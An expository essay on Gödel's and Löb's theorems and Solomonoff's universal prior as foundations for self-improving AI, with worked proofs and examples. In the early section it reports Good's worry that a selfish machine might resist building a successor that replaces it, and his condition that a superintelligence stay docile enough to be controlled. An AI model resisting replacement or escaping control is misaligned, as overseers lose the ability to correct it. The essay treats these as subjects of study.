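# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Solomonoff's theory of induction as foundations for universal artificial intelligence

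## Proof, prediction and the idea of a self-improving machine

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical study of machines that could, in principle, learn or solve anything that any machine can. Researchers in the field build on two older theories. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved limits on what a formal system of mathematics can prove, including about itself. Between 1960 and 1978 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. Writers regularly cite both theories when discussing self-improving machines, which are programs that rewrite their own code or design their own successors. The theories' implications for such machines are less clear than these citations suggest, partly because the best-known argument about self-improvement uses neither theory.

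### The intelligence explosion

That argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess at the principles behind its descendants. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".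 Many later quotations drop this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints it in full.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea behind Good's 1965 argument to a paper he wrote in 1959, and finds that Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it for a larger and more economical design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace itself, a difficulty the 1965 argument passes over. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger,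 but this works only if the machine's interests carry over to the enlarged version.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave the idea of a self-improving machine a timetable and some equations. Its milestones ran from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the modern field began, to a machine many times as capable as the whole computer science community. One milestone was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, which nobody had yet achieved. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, successful in several other areas, had not found good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, and that such a theory might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

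The equations describe what happens once machines do computer science. Let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Let *R* be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Money buys researchers, in other words, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two equations gives:

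d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Since the growth rate depends on the square of *c*, *c* eventually grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*. With *R* at 0.1, this takes about 11 years. That value of *R* corresponded to spending ten million dollars a year, starting when 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain cost 100 million dollars. Solomonoff expected machines to reach that price around 2025.

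Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. Infinities of this sort usually mean that the equations no longer apply, and Solomonoff settled for growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. Solomonoff identified the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. The calculation uses neither Solomonoff's theory of prediction nor any notion of proof.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters",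 meaning disasters, shortages, active prevention or unwillingness to build the next system. Chalmers also distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from the speed explosion in Solomonoff's essay, where faster computers shorten the time needed to design still faster ones, and either could happen without the other.

The step from AI+ to AI++ works by mathematical induction. If every system in the series can build another that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount δ, enough generations will reach superintelligence. This relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought opponents would do best to attack this thesis. If a 10% improvement instead made possible only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains would compound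 to less than 22%, however many generations followed.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity, eleven that leaned towards it or treated it sympathetically, three mild skeptics and seven thorough ones. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the thorough skeptics, objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that every step in the argument is at least δ by stipulation, so a critic has to show that some generation could not take a step of that size. This answer is logically correct, but it doesn't settle whether every generation could in fact take such a step.

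Two of the four endorsements came from people who had spent years on the mathematics of ideal problem solvers. Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), accepted nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but pointed out that Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence, which makes it hard to say what would explode. If everything in a simulated society speeds up uniformly, its members may notice no change, while outsiders may soon see only noise. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), cited both Gödel's 1931 paper and Solomonoff's work and told philosophers to study the universal problem solvers that already existed in theory. These included his own Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Chalmers had mentioned it in a 2010 footnote as a theoretical example of self-improvement that nobody had implemented and that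 faced large practical obstacles.

Schmidhuber's advice does not settle how the two theories bear on the explosion argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes the qualitative question of whether some principle, such as Gödel's theorem, forbids an explosion from the quantitative question of how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compares the latter quantity with the multiplication factor *k* of a nuclear pile, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. A theorem about what is provable does not supply a value of *k* for machine intelligence.

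### Four questions about self-improvement

Asking whether a machine could improve itself hides at least four questions, and the literature often slides from one to another.

Good's argument does not require a machine to prove that a change to itself is an improvement. A designer, human or artificial, can build the new version, run it and the old one on a thousand test problems, and keep whichever does better. A proof would also cover cases that nobody has tried.

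Deciding whether to trust a successor is harder for a machine than judging a single change, because the successor will make its own choices and may build successors in turn. Chalmers discusses a proposal for "provably friendly AI", meaning systems that people could prove will always hold certain benign values and pass them on to every system they create. He considers it optimistic to expect the first advanced systems to be developed under such a heavy constraint, but accepts it as an ideal. Without such a proof, values could be lost in ordinary ways. For example, a machine in a crisis might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right.

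Solomonoff's hoped-for general theory of problem solving bears on whether a machine can learn anything that is learnable, as do some limits on prediction that the 1985 essay lists. However long a machine searches for a good model, a slightly longer search might find a much better one. A public prediction can also change people's behavior and so turn out false. The ability to prove things about its own code is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to learn well.

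Chalmers's argument assumes that every system's intelligence can be measured on a scale, and he concedes that the argument can fail if the scale is changed, perhaps to a logarithmic one. A machine choosing between designs for a successor has a practical version of the same measurement problem, because it has to estimate how well each design will perform, including designs cleverer than itself.

Gödel's work is relevant mainly to proof and trust, and Solomonoff's to learning, but both are relevant to self-knowledge. Explaining this precisely requires some terms from logic and computing.

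### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system is a language with axioms (sentences accepted at the outset) and inference rules for deriving further sentences, such that a computer can check whether any given text is a proof. In a small example, the sentences have the form "*n* is even" or "*n* is not even", where *n* is a whole number. The only axiom is "0 is even", and the only rule allows the step from "*n* is even" to "*n* + 2 is even". A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier sentences in the list. The list "0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even" is a proof that 4 is even, and a program can check it without using the meaning of "even". Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may take great ingenuity or a very long search.

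A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. The tiny system is both. If we replace its axiom with "7 is even", the new system proves that 7, 9 and 11 are even. It is therefore unsound, but it is still consistent because it cannot prove "7 is not even". Adding the axiom "9 is not even" would make it inconsistent as well. Soundness is the stronger property. A sentence and its negation are never both true, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove a contradiction.

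"Provable" always means provable from stated axioms. The original tiny system cannot prove the true sentence "3 is not even", but a system with one more axiom can. A machine's proof that its new code is better than its old code also depends on axioms. If one of them describes the machine's hardware incorrectly, the proof can pass every check and the new code can still be worse.

### Programs and the halting problem

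A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can follow mechanically, such as "print the digit 0 a million times". In 1936 Turing described an idealized computer with a very simple mechanism and unlimited memory, now called a Turing machine. A universal Turing machine is a fixed Turing machine that can run any program supplied to it as input. A laptop is close to a universal machine, except that its memory is limited. It uses the same circuits to play chess or keep accounts, depending on the program. Because programs are text, one program can read, run or rewrite another, or a copy of itself, and self-improving software depends on this ability.

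Reading a program is not always enough to tell what it will do. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. A program that counts upward until it passes ten will stop, while one that searches for an odd number divisible by 2 will run forever. A short proof shows that no single program can solve the halting problem correctly for every program and input.

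Suppose a program H could determine whether any program halts on any given input. Anyone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to determine whether P halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". If D halts on its own text, then H outputs "halts", so D runs forever. If D runs forever on its own text, then H outputs "runs forever", so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

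The result rules out only a single method that settles the question for all programs. Programmers settle it for particular programs every day. A machine choosing a successor could consider only designs it can analyze, though it might pass over better ones.

### Complexity and updating

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* on a fixed universal machine. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because the one-line program above prints them. A record of a million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits. Each program outputs at most one record, so fewer than one record in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. For nearly all the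 others, the shortest program does little more than contain the record and print it.

Bayesian updating revises probabilities in light of data. A learner multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis, called its prior, by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, and it lands heads three times. The probability of this is 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin, so the probability that the coin is fair falls from 1/2 to 1/9. The chance of heads on the next toss, averaged over both hypotheses, is 17/18. A single tail would rule out the two-headed coin. The learner needs a list of hypotheses and their priors before it can apply the rule, and with a poor list it may never predict well, a problem Solomonoff addressed by putting every program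 on the list.

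## 1931 to 1955: what a formal system cannot prove about itself

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to secure mathematics by proving, with elementary methods, that its formal systems are consistent. Gödel tried to contribute to this program in 1930 by reducing the consistency of the theory of real numbers to that of arithmetic. On the way he found that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and this led him to the first incompleteness theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* recounts, he announced it that September in a discussion remark at a conference in Königsberg. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, wrote to him in November about a consequence he had found, the second theorem, but Gödel had already submitted it for publication.

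*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (Gödel, 1931) uses a system adapted from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which derives mathematics from logic. Its argument also works for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...). Some of PA's axioms state basic facts about addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property its formulas can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether any given formula is one of them.

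### Writing proofs as numbers

PA's sentences are about numbers, not about proofs, so Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one version, which assigns 1 to the symbol 0, 2 to the mark ′ (meaning "the next number after"), and 5 to the equals sign. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Raising the first three prime numbers to these powers and multiplying the results gives the formula's code, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factoring a code recovers the expression. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, PA's name for the number 1. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method gives it a code.

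Checking a proof is now a calculation with whole numbers. Gödel showed how to write a formula of arithmetic, here called Proof(*x*, *y*), that holds exactly when *x* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *y*. For any two particular numbers, PA proves either that the relation holds or that it does not. The statement "*A* is provable in PA" becomes the arithmetical sentence "there is a number *x* such that Proof(*x*, code of *A*)", which logicians often abbreviate to □*A*.

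If *A* has a proof, PA can prove □*A* by calculating with that proof's code. If *A* has no proof, then □*A* is false, but proving this means ruling out infinitely many numbers at once, which PA may be unable to do. The halting problem has a similar asymmetry, since running a program can confirm that it halts but not that it will run forever.

### The diagonal lemma

Gödel needed a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable. The general tool for building such sentences is the diagonal lemma. For any formula *A*(*x*) about a number *x*, there is a sentence *D* for which PA proves

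*D* ↔ *A*(code of *D*)

where ↔ means "if and only if".

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives in full, depends on inserting a formula's code into the formula itself. Let sub(*n*) be the code of the sentence that results from replacing the variable in the formula with code *n* by the number *n*. This operation is mechanical, so PA can express it and prove its results. Now let *B*(*x*) be the formula *A*(sub(*x*)), let *k* be the code of *B*(*x*), and let *D* be the sentence *B*(*k*). By definition, *D* is *A*(sub(*k*)). The formula with code *k* is *B*(*x*), so sub(*k*) is the code of *B*(*k*), which is *D*. So *D* is equivalent to *A*(code of *D*), and PA can prove this equivalence. Programmers use a similar trick to write a program that prints its own text.

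The lemma guarantees only that *D* and *A*(code of *D*) are either both true or both false, not that they have the same meaning. People often describe *D* as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property *A*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against taking this too literally.

### The first theorem

Applied to the property of being unprovable, the lemma yields a sentence *G*, the Gödel sentence, for which PA proves

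*G* ↔ not □*G*

Suppose PA proved *G*. The proof would have a code, so PA would also prove □*G*. But PA proves that *G* implies "not □*G*", so it would prove a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability.

Suppose instead that PA proved "not *G*". It would then prove □*G*, which means that some number codes a proof of *G*. No number does, and PA can prove this for each number separately (0 does not code a proof of *G*, 1 does not, and so on). This would be a defect but not a contradiction, because no finite proof can use all the separate refutations. Gödel therefore assumed a stronger condition than consistency, called ω-consistency, which means that the system never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property.

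In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if we choose a different sentence. Rosser's sentence *R* is equivalent to "for every proof of *R*, there is a proof of 'not *R*' with a smaller code". Suppose PA is consistent and proves *R*, and let *n* be the code of the proof. PA can prove that none of the finitely many numbers below *n* codes a proof of "not *R*". PA therefore proves that *R* has a proof with no smaller proof of "not *R*". This is equivalent to "not *R*", so PA proves both *R* and "not *R*", which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that PA is consistent and proves "not *R*", and let *m* be the code of that proof. PA can prove that no number up to *m* codes a proof of *R*. It follows in PA that any proof of *R* has a code above *m*, so the proof of "not *R*" coded by *m* is smaller. PA thus proves *R*, which is again a contradiction.

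The theorem holds for every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, including the standard axioms of set theory. Adding *G* as an axiom does not make the system complete. The enlarged system has more proofs, so it has a different provability formula and a new Gödel sentence.

### The second theorem and Löb's theorem

The consistency of PA can also be stated in arithmetic. Let Con be the sentence "not □(0 = 1)", which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The argument that a consistent PA does not prove *G* is elementary enough for PA to carry out, so PA proves that Con implies "not □*G*", and hence that Con implies *G*. If PA proved Con, it would therefore also prove *G*. A consistent PA does not prove *G*, so it does not prove Con either, which is Gödel's second theorem.

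Gödel only sketched this proof and promised the details in a sequel that never appeared. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays published the first detailed version in 1939. The details depend on how the formula for provability is built. Suppose we count a sentence as provable only if it has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of its negation, as in Rosser's argument. PA can then prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the second theorem fails for this version of "consistency". To exclude such cases, logicians require the provability formula to meet three derivability conditions:

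1. If PA proves *A*, then PA proves □*A*.
2. PA proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*), where → means "if … then".
3. PA proves □*A* → □□*A*.

The second condition means that PA can prove that if *A* and "if *A* then *B*" are theorems of PA, then so is *B*. The third is a version of the first that PA can prove.

These conditions go back to Martin Löb's 1955 paper *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. The American logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and Löb proved that it is. At the suggestion of an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin, Löb presented the result in a more general form: if PA proves □*S* → *S*, then PA proves *S*.

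To prove this, assume that PA proves □*S* → *S*. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *L* for which PA proves *L* ↔ (□*L* → *S*). Then:

1. PA proves *L* → (□*L* → *S*), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By the first derivability condition, PA proves that the sentence in step 1 is provable. Two uses of the second condition then give □*L* → (□□*L* → □*S*).
3. The third condition gives □*L* → □□*L*. With step 2, this yields □*L* → □*S*.
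4. Together with the assumption □*S* → *S*, this yields □*L* → *S*.
5. By the other half of the equivalence, □*L* → *S* implies *L*. So PA proves *L*.
6. By the first condition, PA proves □*L*.
7. Steps 4 and 6 yield *S*.

Löb noted that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let *B* be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is *A*", where *A* is any sentence. If *B* is true, then *A* is true. That conditional is *B* itself, so *B* is true, and therefore so is *A*. In PA the argument is harmless because it uses provability instead of truth, and PA does not generally prove that provable sentences are true.

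The second theorem is the special case where *S* is 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con. If PA proved Con, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem also limits what PA can prove about its own soundness. PA cannot express its soundness in one sentence, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, the set of all sentences of the form □*S* → *S*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence only when it already proves *S*, which makes the sentence useless.

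The restriction does not apply to individual proofs that have already been found. For any particular text *t*, PA proves "if *t* is a proof of *S*, then *S*". If *t* is a proof of *S*, then PA proves *S* and therefore the conditional. If *t* is not a proof of *S*, PA proves that it is not, and the conditional follows trivially. A machine that reasons in PA can therefore act on any proof it has checked. But it has no general assurance about proofs it has not seen, including those that a successor with the same axioms will find later. Researchers on self-improving agents call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

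### A consistent system with a false axiom

We assume that PA is consistent and add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" ("not Con"). The new system is consistent. Otherwise, PA would refute the new axiom and so prove Con, which the second theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, so the new system is unsound. It even proves its own inconsistency, because every proof in PA is also a proof in the new system. Gödel remarked in 1931 that consistent systems of this kind exist.

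The new system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, yet it refutes this for 0, 1, and every other particular number. Logicians explain this using non-standard models, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra "infinite" elements after the ordinary numbers. In a non-standard model of the new system, the code of the supposed contradiction is one of these extra elements, so it does not correspond to any finite proof.

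A machine that relied on this system would be wrong about how some programs behave. One such program searches through all PA proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The system proves that this program halts, but it runs forever, so the machine could wait indefinitely for it to finish.

A consistent extension of PA cannot make the opposite error. If it proves that a program never halts, then the program never halts. If the program did halt, its run would be a finite calculation that the system could reproduce step by step, so the system would also prove that the program halts and would be inconsistent. Consistency therefore justifies trusting a proof that a program will never do something, provided that the program runs as described. Trusting a proof that a program will eventually do something requires the system to be sound for such claims, not just consistent.

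### Adding the missing axioms

People who believe that PA's axioms are true should also accept Con, so they can add it as an axiom. The resulting system, PA₁, proves that PA is consistent but, by the second theorem, cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA₁ gives PA₂, and so on. A single larger system can contain the axioms of all these systems. A computer can still recognize that system's axioms, so the second theorem applies again, and the process can continue.

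Labeling the later stages requires ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then by ω + ω, and much later by ω × ω, ω^ω and taller towers of powers. The first ordinal beyond all the finite towers is ε₀. Counting down from any ordinal ends after finitely many steps, even though counting up can go on forever. For example, the first step down from ω must lead to a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million more steps are possible.

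Turing studied such sequences of systems in 1939. He proved that if a sentence of the form "every number has the property *P*" is true, and a computer can check *P* for each number, then some version of stage ω + 1 proves the sentence. Stage ω combines the axioms of the earlier stages, so a program has to list those stages. Stage ω + 1 has different versions because many programs could do this.

Turing's program lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, testing the numbers for *P* as it goes. If it finds a number without *P*, it also lists stage ω + 1. Stage ω would then include the axioms of stage ω + 1, one of which is that stage ω is consistent, so by the second theorem stage ω would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if any number lacks *P*, stage ω is inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 has the consistency of stage ω as an axiom, so it proves that every number has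 *P*.

However, the program correctly describes stage ω only if every number does have *P*, so trusting the proof requires already knowing that its conclusion is true. In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman proved that adding a strong form of the soundness schema at each stage, instead of a consistency statement, makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable at some stage. This result also depends on choosing the right descriptions of the ordinals, and no program can determine in general which descriptions are correct.

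With ordinary descriptions, the process still makes gains, since each stage proves the consistency of the ones before it. But the first step depends on believing that PA is sound. Someone who doubts PA has no better reason to trust PA₁, and a machine that starts with a false axiom carries it into every later stage.

### Three ways round the second theorem

Gerhard Gentzen, a German logician, proved in 1936 that PA is consistent. In outline, he gave each proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀ and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. A single such proof would therefore produce an endless descent through the ordinals, which is impossible. PA can formalize everything in the argument except the principle that every descent from ε₀ ends, or more exactly the corresponding form of induction. The second theorem therefore implies that PA cannot prove this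 principle. Many mathematicians find the principle convincing, including some who reject much of set theory, but it is an additional assumption, so Gentzen's proof is useful only to someone who finds it at least as credible as the consistency of PA.

Dan Willard, an American computer scientist, weakened the formal system instead. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) starts from the old idea of adding an axiom to a system which states that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the system and this axiom together. A version of the diagonal lemma makes such an axiom possible, and the enlarged system immediately proves its own consistency. If the starting system is PA, the enlarged system is inconsistent, by the second theorem. Willard avoided this by dropping the assumption that any two numbers have a product. His systems use subtraction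 and division, which never produce larger numbers, and restate facts about multiplication in those terms.

If a system also drops the assumption that any two numbers have a sum, it can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. If it keeps that assumption, it can do so only for restricted kinds of proof that use no intermediate lemmas and may be far longer. Little improvement is possible, because Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent system with the usual basic axioms for sums and products can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, and Robert Solovay extended this to some systems that assume only that every number has a next one. Willard conceded that the self-verifying systems are "clearly awkward in some serious respects". A version of Löb's theorem also applies to them, so they cannot prove the full soundness schema, only a weaker version in which provable statements hold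 for numbers that are not unusually large. A machine using such a system could prove that it would never derive a contradiction, but it could not prove in general that its successor's theorems were true.

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, rejects the usual reading of the second theorem. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) proposes treating consistency as an infinite series of claims: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. PA proves each of them. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) also describes a program, called a selector, that takes any number and outputs a PA proof of the corresponding claim. PA proves that the selector always works. Artemov argues that this establishes consistency in Hilbert's sense, which concerned only actual finite proofs, whereas Con also excludes the infinite "proofs"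 found in non-standard models.

The selector finds the most complex formula in the proof it receives. No formula defines truth for all of arithmetic, but for each level of complexity there is one that defines truth up to that level. Using the formula for that level, the selector shows that every line of the proof is true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. More complex proofs require more of PA's axioms, and no finite set of them is enough for every proof. If a finite set were enough, Artemov explains, PA would prove Con in the ordinary way.

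One objection is that a trivial selector meets the same formal requirements. It checks whether the number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation that shows this. If so, it derives the required claim from the contradiction, from which anything follows. PA proves that this selector always works too, although the selector gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes it by requiring a sound informal argument behind the selector. He replies that the usual approach also needs an informal judgment to exclude Rosser's version of consistency, which is a fair point about what counts as expressing consistency.

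Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019 that PA cannot prove the consistency of PA₁, or of anything stronger, by this method. In *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), Gadsby calls this "a firm upper limit on Artemov's program", but shows that the method works for infinitely many sound extensions of PA.

Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying themselves, and that the result undercuts J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that minds surpass machines. The first conclusion goes too far if verification includes trusting proofs in advance. Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so Con remains unprovable. PA proves that, for every number, there is a proof that the number does not code a contradiction. Inferring from this that no number codes a contradiction requires the principle that whatever PA proves is true, which PA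 cannot prove in general, by Löb's theorem.

### What the theorems leave open

Every sentence is provable in some system, because provability depends on the axioms. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for ordinary mathematics. Some useful theories are complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the standard elementary theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry. In each of these, a program can determine whether any given sentence is provable.

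There are a few natural statements that PA cannot prove. The best known is Goodstein's theorem of 1944. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The numbers usually grow enormous at first, but the sequence always reaches 0. The proof matches the sequence with a descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove the theorem. Gregory Chaitin found a much larger gap between what is true and what is provable among statements about Kolmogorov complexity. Still, neither example prevents a machine from proving ordinary facts about its software, for instance that a new sorting routine always returns a correctly sorted list and takes fewer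 steps than the old one.

The theorems concern whether a proof exists, however long it is, so they also place no limit on how quickly or skillfully a machine can find proofs. Two machines with the same axioms can in principle prove the same theorems, but one might find in a second a proof that takes the other a million years. The slower machine could improve itself to match the faster one without any new theorem becoming provable from its axioms.

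## 1960 to 1978: Solomonoff's prediction by weighing all programs

As a student at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, Ray Solomonoff took courses from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who hoped to derive probabilities from logic. Solomonoff wanted a general method by which machines could learn from data, and he reduced the problem to assigning probabilities to what comes next in a long sequence of symbols, given its start. The sequence could record temperatures, English sentences or the results of experiments, but it has to contain all the information the predictor can use.

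At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, its organizer John McCarthy suggested that if a machine had printed the start of the sequence, whatever it printed next would be a reasonable prediction of the rest (Gács and Vitányi, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, 2011). The participants did not develop it further. The idea's weakness is that many different machines could have printed the same start, and they would continue it differently.

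Solomonoff proposed predicting with all programs and giving shorter ones more weight. He first published the idea in a technical report in February 1960, which he revised that November. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) quotes the central passages. A sequence whose shortest description has *n* binary digits gets the probability 2^−*n*, so each extra digit halves it. Solomonoff then added that if a sequence has several descriptions, each should contribute to its probability.

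Solomonoff followed with two papers in 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), he set out four models of prediction and conceded that "few rigorous results are presented". One model gives a sequence a probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Another averages over all computable ways of assigning probabilities. Solomonoff already knew that this average was not computable, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*. Solomonoff had heuristic arguments that three of the models were equivalent, and thought the fourth probably was too.

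Part II applies the models to three problems, which Solomonoff summarized in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, he recovered Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* heads in *n* tosses. Seven heads in ten tosses, for example, give 8/12. He used rougher approximations for sequences in which each symbol depends on earlier ones. For the third problem, finding a grammar that fits a set of sentences, he got plausible results from a model he called inadequate.

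In the early formulas, the weights of all texts also added up to infinity. There are 2^*n* binary texts of length *n*, so if each has the weight 2^−*n*, the texts of each length have a total weight of 1. Solomonoff corrected for this with extra factors that made longer texts count less. Around 1970, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a cleaner definition. Levin was a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, who had been studying randomness and information when he independently arrived at the idea of measuring complexity by program length, which Solomonoff had reached as a by-product of his work on prediction.

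### The universal prior

The modern definition uses a universal machine that reads its input one bit at a time, never going back, and cannot erase anything it has printed. Suppose we feed it random bits by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that its output begins with *x*. A particular program *p* of |*p*| bits comes up with probability 2^−|*p*|, so

*M*(*x*) = sum of 2^−|*p*| over all minimal programs *p* for *x*

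A program is minimal for *x* if its output begins with *x* but would not if the program's last bit were removed. Without this condition, the sum would also count every copy of the program with useless bits added to its end.

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol by conditioning *M* on the data so far. The probability that the next symbol is 1, given the data *x*, is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* followed by 1.

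A toy machine with five programs shows how this works:

| Program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 forever | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 and 1 alternately, starting with 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | a copy of the input bits that follow | 1/4, halved for each bit copied |
| 110 | three 0s, then 1 forever | 1/8 |
| 111 | 1 forever | 1/8 |

Suppose the data are 000. Three minimal programs produce them: 00, 110, and 10000, which is the copying program followed by the data. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, so *M*(000) = 13/32.

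If the next symbol is 0, the programs that fit are 00 and 100000, and *M*(0000) = 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. If it is 1, they are 110 and 100001, and *M*(0001) = 1/8 + 1/64 = 9/64. The machine therefore gives 0 a probability of 17/26, or about 65%, and 1 a probability of about 35%. If the next symbol is a fourth 0, program 110 no longer fits, and the probability of a fifth rises to 33/34.

This is ordinary Bayesian updating with programs as hypotheses. The copying program serves as the hypothesis that the data are coin tosses, because every sequence of a given length is equally likely under it. No data can rule it out, but its weight halves with every symbol, so it soon becomes negligible if a shorter program keeps predicting correctly.

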